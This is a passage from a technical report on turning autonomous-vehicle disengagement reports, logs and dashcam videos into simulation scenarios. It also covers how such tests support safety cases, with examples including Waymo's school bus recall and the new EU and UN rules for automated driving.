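Waymo has also simulated crashes that did not involve its own vehicles. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues requested the police reports, scene diagrams, photographs and any data recorder files for the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the movements without knowing that the work was for Waymo. In 72 of the crashes, the researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

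If the original driver was 20 mph over the speed limit, Waymo's software, which keeps to the limit, would reach the collision point late and miss the other car without having done anything to avoid it. The researchers timed each run so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and started the ego vehicle far enough back that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other one. Anyone replaying a disengagement with software that drives slower or faster than the original vehicle has to make a similar adjustment.

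Scanlon and colleagues report that the software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had set off the conflict. This is the easier test, since such conflicts often begin with something the software is designed not to do, such as running a red light. In the 39 simulations where it replaced the driver who had to respond, the software prevented 82 percent of the crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. In the remaining 8 percent, another vehicle still struck it from behind.

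The other driver never reacted in these runs, which made the test stricter. But each crash had only one reconstruction and one outcome, so the percentages don't include the uncertainty in the police evidence.

### Turning events into regression tests

Engineers rerun regression tests on every new software version to check that old faults haven't come back. Waymo was already adding disengagements to a library of these tests in 2020. The same year, Aurora described how it turned one disengagement into simulations. A vehicle ahead had suddenly veered into a parking space, Aurora's software hesitated to steer around it, and the operators took over. After reviewing the footage, the engineers made 50 simulations, one that reproduced the scene exactly and others that changed details such as the speed of the parking vehicle. The variations matter because a fix that works only at the recorded speed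 would pass the exact copy.

A fleet without test drivers produces no such takeovers, so something else has to pick out the events. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model named the Critic that flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips. Waymo then generates better behavior for each event and trains the driving software on it. The Critic checks the fix in simulation before the software goes through Waymo's release criteria. The driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. If that model tends to overlook something, such as an unusual kind of trailer, all three may overlook it, and a faulty fix would pass the check. Waymo gives no figures on how often fixes verified this way work on the road.

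Baidu describes a similar use for Apollo World, in which developers replay a recorded event and vary it to test whether they have fixed a known issue.

### Rebuilding what the sensors saw

Once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, the driving software needs images from places where no camera was, and neural reconstruction can supply them. The most common method now, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many small, blurry, colored blobs in three dimensions. The method adjusts the blobs until images rendered from them match the recorded ones. Moving vehicles get their own sets of blobs, so the simulator can move them separately. The result reproduces the recorded street, lighting and vehicles more closely than a hand-built simulator can.

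The reconstruction is less reliable where the log has little data. Li and colleagues measured this by running the object detectors of two published driving systems, UniAD and VAD, on real and rebuilt images. They scored detection accuracy by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| | Real images | Rebuilt, on the recorded path | Rebuilt, 3 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.242 |
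| VAD | 0.202 | 0.170 | 0.149 |

AETHER did better here than the six methods it was compared with, but UniAD's score still fell 30 percent while the vehicle was on the recorded path. Moving the vehicle 3 m sideways lowered the score much less.

Li and colleagues mark each moment of a run as trusted or not, depending on how far the vehicle has strayed from the recorded path. The limits are 3 m to the side for UniAD, 2 m for VAD, and 10 degrees in heading. They set these limits by comparing against rebuilt images on the recorded path, so the images at a trusted moment can still be much worse than real ones. In reactive traffic, 64 percent of the ego vehicle's at-fault collisions happened at trusted moments. The rest may have been caused by the driving software or by the renderer.

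For the cut-in, the reconstruction therefore suits software that brakes in its lane better than software that moves into the next one, because a lane is about 3.5 m wide. AETHER also doesn't model traffic lights or weather yet, so it can't be used for some disengagements.

Braking in lane can also cause trouble, because it changes the angle from which the cameras see the other car, and the log may not show the side they now see. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RECAST* with a planner that drives from camera images, changing how the other car was drawn but not its prescribed movement. Of 54 runs, 12 ended without a collision when the car was rebuilt from the log in the usual way, and 34 did when it was a complete 3D model generated from one logged image. At least 22 verdicts therefore depended on how one car was drawn. Nobody drove these situations for real, so the second set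 of verdicts may not be right.

Generative models avoid the visual gaps by making up what the log lacks. Waymo (2026) showed a simulation that follows a real event and then switches to camera and lidar images generated by its World Model. The company says that pure reconstruction breaks down visually when the new route differs too much from the original, while its model stays realistic. But a realistic image of the far side of a truck is still a guess, so a developer should label it "invented" like any other guess.

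### Starting from a dashcam video

Outsiders can sometimes get a video of an event, which contains much more detail than a narrative. Miao, Fainekos and colleagues (2024), in *From Dashcam Videos to Driving Simulations*, had GPT-4o turn crash videos into Scenic scripts for CARLA. They gave it 20 simulated videos paired with their scripts as examples. They then used a second GPT-4o prompt to compare the real and simulated videos on ten features, such as whether a car cuts in or the road is wet, and sent any mismatch back for correction.

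Of 50 randomly chosen crashes, 32 were processed without human help, taking about 1.5 minutes each. The other 18 failed because of errors such as commands that Scenic doesn't support. The method worked poorly on night scenes and heavy traffic, and the researchers hadn't formally measured its accuracy. In one case a pedestrian replaced an animal because CARLA has no animals.

The ten features include no speeds or distances, so a cut-in with any gap would pass the comparison. The tester therefore has about as much information as a good narrative would have given.

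More recent work recovers the measurements from video. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs work zones in 17 US cities from ordinary dashcam videos, with real distances and map locations. This could help with construction zones, which are hard to rebuild from a sentence. However, its closed-loop tests give the planner exact positions, so they can't reveal a missed detection. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi and Carste, 2026) converts a camera recording with known camera positions into a CARLA scenario and uses Gaussian splatting for the images. In the paper's one real drive, the software behaved more as it had on the road with these images than with CARLA's own. The tool rebuilds the road and the parked vehicles, so a tester would apparently still have to script the car that cuts in.

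### Which route to take

| Starting point | Cost per event | What it can match | Who has it | Can outsiders check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written report | Minutes of computing, plus a person's review | The story | Anyone, if the report is public | Yes, against the text |
| Dashcam video | Minutes for a script, more for a measured scene | The story, and the motion if the method measures it | Anyone with the video | Yes, against the video |
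| Police file | Expert work on each crash | The story and estimated motion | Anyone who obtains the records | Partly, with an expert |
| Vehicle log with reactive traffic | Low once a company has built the tools | Story and motion, plus real sensor data near the recorded path | The developer | Only if the developer releases the log |
| Log with neural reconstruction | Extra computing for every scene | The same, plus approximate images a few meters off the path | The developer, or researchers using public driving data | Only with public data |

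The most faithful methods are the hardest for outsiders to check. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the developer Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7 percent by its own method, and Waymo cites internal benchmarks. Axios notes that other companies don't share measurements like Waabi's. Companies that redact even the narrative of a crash are unlikely to publish the recording.

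A written report is still the better starting point in several situations. It may be the only record, as with most of the California archive. It is also easier to reuse, because a scenario file describes the road and the other car for any vehicle. A log contains images from one vehicle's cameras, and a company whose cameras are mounted elsewhere can't feed them straight into its own software. A scenario written from a report also suits wide variations, such as the same cut-in on a wet road at night, because it has no recorded path to depart from.

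Developers should read the narrative first, even when they have complete logs. The log records when the driver braked, but not whether the driver was worried about the car cutting in or the cyclist beside it, and the test oracle depends on which it was.

A developer can also combine the two sources by taking the gap, the two speeds, the lane width and the duration of the lane change from the log, writing them into an ordinary scenario file, and basing the oracle on the driver's reason. Publishing those five numbers next to the narrative would reveal no camera images and little about the software, and it would let outsiders build a cut-in that matches the motion of the real one as well as its description.

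## What the tests can support in a safety case

Suppose a developer has turned a cut-in report into a scenario, checked it against the vehicle's log, and run the new software through it many times without a collision. How much these passes add to a safety case depends on what the developer wants to prove.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that could be false, such as "the vehicle stops for school buses". Evidence is what the developer offers to support the claim, such as test results, analyses and driving records. The argument explains why the evidence makes the claim credible. Broad claims rest on narrower ones, and the broadest is usually that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk where it will operate.

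Converted reports can support some of these claims better than others.

| Claim | What the argument needs | Can converted reports provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fault behind this takeover no longer occurs under stated conditions | The old version fails as it did on the road, and the new version passes repeatedly | Yes, with the vehicle's recordings |
| The developer tests for the hazards its drivers have reported | A list that links each reported hazard to a scenario and a suitable oracle | Yes |
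| Cut-ins cause at most one crash per million miles | How often cut-ins occur, and how often the software fails in a fair sample of them | Only in part |
| The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk on its streets | The same for every situation, plus hardware, security, remote staff and more | No |

In the first row, the conditions are part of the claim. For the cut-in, an accurate claim would be "the planner avoids contact when a car cuts in 12 m ahead at closing speeds up to 10 m/s, on a dry road, if it receives exact positions". Leaving out the last condition would make this a claim about the whole vehicle, when the test covered only the planner.

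The second claim is modest, but a reviewer can check it by picking a report at random and asking for the matching test. The list of rejected reports is also useful, because a hazard that the tester couldn't convert for lack of detail is still a known hazard, and the developer needs other evidence for it.

### A fix that did not end the behavior

Even a sound test of a fix can leave the wider problem unsolved, as Waymo's school bus recall shows. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its robotaxis predict the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were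 still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo found the first known case of its cars illegally passing a school bus, from September 22, while monitoring its fleet. On October 30 it decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and between November 5 and 17 it updated every affected car "following successful validation". It gives no details of that validation, such as which scenarios it ran or whether it used simulation or a track. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

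The violations continued. According to a district letter in NHTSA's files, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five of them happened after a November 5 letter in which Waymo gave assurances about the update. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars didn't receive it until November 17.

An incident on January 12, 2026, is more informative. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a five-lane street. The car sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also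 passed the bus.

The recalled fault apparently was not involved in the January event. The car stopped and waited until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A regression test built from the September event would include a bus and a waiting car but no remote assistant, so the software could pass it every time and still do what it did in January.

A better claim would describe the behavior ("the vehicle does not pass a school bus with its stop arm out"), with a test for each way it could go wrong. One scenario would reproduce the mistaken prediction, another would include a stop arm that is hard to make out on camera, and a third would include a wrong answer from the remote assistant. The third is easy to simulate because the tester can have the simulated assistant reply "No" and check whether the vehicle drives past flashing lights that are visible to its own cameras.

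By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" and had collected data with the district on different light patterns and conditions. Engineers can turn such data into test variants.

NHTSA reopened the Waymo school bus matter on November 9, 2026, with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

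Neither count gives a failure rate per stopped school bus, because that would require knowing how many the cars met in each period. But failures this frequent are easy to monitor. The Austin district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week, at which two school weeks without a violation would happen by chance only about 5 percent of the time. A developer can therefore learn within weeks whether such a fix has worked on the road. It can't do that for a failure that occurs once in 50 million miles, so it has to rely much more on tests.

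### From passed tests to a crash rate

A crash rate combines how often each situation arises with how often the software fails in it:

R = Σ eᵢ · pᵢ + U

Here R is the number of crashes per mile, eᵢ is the exposure to scenario i, or how many times it occurs per mile, and pᵢ is the probability that the software crashes the vehicle when it does. U is the crash rate from all situations that aren't on the list.

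A test can estimate pᵢ. Suppose a tester draws 300 independent cut-ins and the software avoids a crash in all of them. If the true crash probability were p, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is 0.00994. So at 95 percent confidence, the software crashes in at most about 1 percent of such cut-ins. For other numbers of crash-free runs, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

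If cut-ins like these occur once per 10,000 miles, the upper bound on the crash rate from this scenario alone is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one per million miles. The cut-in rate and the run of passes are both invented for this example.

Real driving contains many types of scenario, and the bounds on their crash rates add up. With 100 types, each as common as this one and each with 300 clean runs, the total bound is one crash per 10,000 miles, which is too high to be useful. Lowering it to one per million miles by bounding each type separately would take 30,000 clean runs of each, or 3 million in all. Sampling from all 100 types together, in proportion to how often they occur, takes far fewer runs. Together they come up once per 100 miles, so the failure probability has to be below 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean runs in total.

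The calculation depends on several conditions.

- **The samples follow real traffic.** Speeds, gaps and weather have to occur in the test as often as they do on the road.
- **The samples are independent.** Running one concrete scenario 300 times measures only how much its result varies. If engineers change the software after each failure until all 300 runs pass, they need a fresh set of draws.
- **The simulator is valid.** If it hides one real failure in every 50 cut-ins, the true failure probability is at least 2 percent, and no number of clean runs will reveal it. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, one of the 15 runs that simulation had labeled safe was unsafe.
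- **The exposure describes the same events as the samples.** Dividing the number of cut-in takeovers by the miles driven gives the rate of cut-ins that worried a test driver, not the rate of all cut-ins. A tester who uses that figure also has to draw the samples from cut-ins that worried drivers.

Public disengagement reports alone satisfy none of the four, because they don't include speeds or count unreported cut-ins. A developer with fleet recordings can come much closer to satisfying them.

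### Why dangerous variants give the wrong rate

Many of the methods in earlier sections deliberately look for hard cases. This is the right way to find faults, but it does not meet the first condition.

The software in the earlier example avoids a crash at closing speeds up to about 10.4 m/s when a car cuts in 12 m ahead. To challenge it, a tester picks 300 closing speeds spread evenly between 9 and 13 m/s, and about 65 percent of the runs end in a crash. Multiplying that rate by one cut-in per 10,000 miles would give about one crash every 15,000 miles.

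If only one cut-in in 500 in real traffic closes at more than 9 m/s, and only one in five of those exceeds 10.4 m/s, then one cut-in in 2,500 leads to a crash, or one crash per 25 million miles. The first figure would then be too high by a factor of about 1,600, even though every simulator run was correct.

Easy variants cause the opposite error. In the earlier example with default speeds, all 2,000 variations of the cut-in were gentle. Software that passed them all would have an upper bound of 0.15 percent on its failure rate, but the bound would apply only to cut-ins that almost any software can handle.

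A tester can keep the dangerous variants and correct for them by weighting each run. The weight is how often such a cut-in happens on the road divided by how often the tester chose it. This method, called importance sampling, finds rare crashes with far fewer runs than random draws would need. However, the weights have to come from measured traffic, and any dataset has the fewest examples of extreme cut-ins. The tester also has to know what happens at closing speeds below 9 m/s, where this test had no runs. Software that copes with hard cut-ins probably copes with easy ones too, though some researchers dispute that.

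### Critics of scenario-based testing

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems: What Really Matters and What Doesn't* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that many test methods can't support the conclusions people draw from them. It describes two kinds of wrong verdict.

In a false rejection, the software fails a test that the vehicle could never have passed, because the tester ignored how hard it can brake or accelerate. The unavoidable cut-in at 23 m/s would be an example. Li, Sifakis and colleagues say most methods that generate critical scenarios have this problem. In a false acceptance, the software passes because the test demands too little. In their example, a vehicle approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without adjusting, so the tester can't tell whether the software checked the light or would have driven through a red one. In their view, a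 good test forces the vehicle to observably change what it is doing.

Testers can avoid both errors with work on each scenario, for example by checking the braking needed and by running a careful reference driver. The paper's other objection is harder to answer, because it concerns the driving software itself. Most test methods, the researchers say, assume that it has two properties:

- **Rationality:** if it passes a difficult test, it also passes easier ones of the same kind.
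- **Determinacy:** if it completes a maneuver from one starting state, it can also complete it from any state it passes through on the way.

Most of the eight openly available driving systems tested lacked properties such as rationality. Software without rationality might brake for the cut-in at 20 m/s but swerve at 17 m/s and hit a car in the next lane. A result such as "fails above 20.4 m/s" would be misleading, because the software could also fail at lower speeds.

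The cut-in also shows how determinacy can fail. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the software takes half a second to react, then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops closing before the cars touch. Half a second after braking starts, the gap is 3 m and the closing speed is 6 m/s. If a tester starts a new run from that state and the software again takes half a second to react, the cars touch. A tester who assumed that one successful run covers every state along the way would miss this failure. It matters on the road only if traffic can produce that starting state suddenly.

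Li, Sifakis and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are currently impossible for the properties that matter most, and they recommend designing driving software to be rational and determinate from the start. Such software would need much less testing, because passing a test at the limit would cover the easier cases.

This criticism applies to methods that infer untested cases from tested ones. It doesn't undermine the 300 random draws, which don't assume that hard cases predict easy ones, because both appear in the sample as often as they do on the road. An erratic system fails some of the draws. Random draws take a lot of testing, though, and a developer needs fewer of them the more reliably the software's results on hard cases predict its results on easy ones.

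The researchers consider ordinary road testing necessary but say it does not cover rare incidents effectively, which is the main argument for scenario-based testing. They do not propose replacing scenarios with mileage.

### How complete the list is

The calculation so far leaves out U, the crashes that come from situations that are not on the list. For a scenario on the list, the tester can say which speeds, gaps and weather conditions the runs have covered. It is much harder to know whether the list includes every kind of scenario.

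A developer can estimate the chance that the next conflict will be of a new type by counting the types that have occurred only once. If 500 recorded conflicts include 40 such types, the chance is about 40/500, or 8 percent. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, requires the 500 conflicts to be a fair sample of driving. It also depends on how finely the developer defines the types. If all cut-ins count as one type, new types will seem rare, but a cut-in by a truck towing a boat may still be new to the software.

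Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that rare events could defeat the usual cycle of driving, finding failures and fixing them, depending on how those events are distributed. The invented figures below illustrate his argument.

| | A few fairly common surprises | Many very rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
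| Each kind occurs once per | 1 million miles | 1 billion miles |
| A surprise of some kind occurs once per | 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
| Kinds found and fixed in 10 million miles | All 10 | About 100 |
| Afterward, a surprise occurs once per | Far more than 1 billion miles | 101,000 miles |

At the start, both fleets meet surprises equally often. After 10 million miles, fixing faults has nearly eliminated surprises for the first fleet but reduced them by only 1 percent for the second. A suite of converted reports has the same limit, because each report adds one event that has already happened. Varying the reports helps if one fix covers a whole family of events. Koopman also recommends generalizing from observed events, and says vehicles need a way to detect unfamiliar situations so that they can respond cautiously.

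Reported events are also a biased sample of what happens, because test drivers miss some and because reporting depends on what equipment is there to record them. The Austin school bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms that photograph passing vehicles, according to NTSB. A district without such cameras would probably have reported fewer violations for the same behavior by the same cars. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

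Real driving can put an upper limit on U. Driving 9 million miles without a crash in an unlisted situation shows, at 95 percent confidence, that such crashes occur at most once per 3 million miles. This limit holds only for the software that drove those miles. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles couldn't have revealed the school bus fault, which a software release introduced a month later. Developers therefore need evidence that a limit from old miles still applies to new software, and rerunning a large suite of old events on each release is one of the better ways to get it.

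### One developer's release test

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the checks Waymo uses to judge its software. The check covers conflicts that another road user starts and that call for urgent action, such as a hard cut-in. Waymo collects the scenarios from human crash data, its own driving and experts' knowledge of the area where the cars will operate. It runs the software through them in simulation and compares the software's collisions and expected serious injuries with those of a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the conflict.

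Comparing the software with a model of an attentive driver is demanding, because many real drivers are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. It also doesn't require a crash rate. Software that does at least as well as the model on a fair set of conflicts has met the criterion, whatever the exposure. But a fair set still needs the right mix of scenarios, since software could beat the model on average by doing very well in common conflicts and badly in a rare one.

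The researchers report that as they added scenarios, the collection converged on a representative set for the area. This directly addresses the worry about completeness, and it is plausible for broad types of conflict because two paths can cross in only a limited number of ways. It is less convincing for what the sensors see. A child riding a scooter in a circle is an ordinary crossing conflict in terms of paths but may look unlike anything in the training data.

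Such a check would probably have missed the school bus fault, because no other road user started a conflict and nobody collided. Waymo also uses other checks, and a test of compliance with traffic rules would be the natural way to catch this fault.

### What regulators and standards ask for

California replaced its disengagement reports with a system that relies much more on the safety case. Companies must now submit one to get a permit, and it must address at least 14 areas, according to Inside Global Tech. The California DMV doesn't prescribe a single standard because, it says, none covers the whole subject. Companies must state which standards and methods they used and explain how their evidence supports the case, but they don't have to hand over all of that evidence. A reviewer may therefore read that a company tested its software on 10,000 scenarios without seeing any of the scenario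 files.

The state also requires at least 100,000 total test miles before a light vehicle can enter driverless commercial service. Driving all of them without a crash would show only that crashes occur at most once per 33,000 miles. The mileage can reveal gross faults, but the rest of the argument has to come from the safety case. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

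The European Union does define it. Under European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. That is a comparison of rates, so a company that wants to prove it needs exposure data as well as passed tests. The regulation relies heavily on scenarios, and it sorts them into three groups that fit converted reports quite well:

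| Group | Meaning | Example from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Foreseeable, non-critical traffic | A gentle cut-in, or a parked van in the lane |
| Critical | Rare conditions or weaknesses that lead to emergency operation | A cut-in at 20 m/s with low sun in the cameras |
| Failure | A component of the system or vehicle fails | Apple's "Motion planning timed out" |

In March 2026 the European Commission lifted its limit of 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, but only for automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a list of test scenarios for this use. For example, the tester places the smallest road user that the system can detect behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in a parking space, and the car has to stop each time. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios. A fixed list is reasonable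 for cars that never exceed 30 km/h in a parking area, but a list for city driving would have to be longer.

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted the most important new rules on June 24, 2026. They require autonomous vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and virtual test tools that meet credibility criteria, and they must monitor their vehicles in service. The rules exist in two versions with different legal effects.

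The first is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize one another's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the legal procedure takes longer. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

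The second is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The United States supported the rules, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for public comment on the draft, including how it might relate to future American rules.

Both versions set few fixed tests. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft set no single performance figure. This avoids a test that developers could train for, but it leaves each authority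 to decide how much evidence is enough. Guidance on interpreting the rules may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Industry standards cover part of the method. UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address but doesn't prescribe specific tests or pass criteria. ISO 34502, from 2022, describes a process for evaluating safety with scenarios on limited-access highways. It focuses on reasonably foreseeable and preventable dangers, so an unavoidable cut-in doesn't count against the software. ISO 34505, from 2025, covers evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases, which is similar to choosing values and oracles for a converted report.

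Under the UN rules, authorities will also run their own tests to confirm what a company has told them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a European Commission proposal would have them choose scenarios based on the system, the conditions it was designed for and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the company's safety claims. If the assessor relies mostly on the company's own list, a hazard that the company overlooked will be missing from both sets of tests. Scenarios converted from public reports about other companies' vehicles would help, because the company under review had no part in choosing them.
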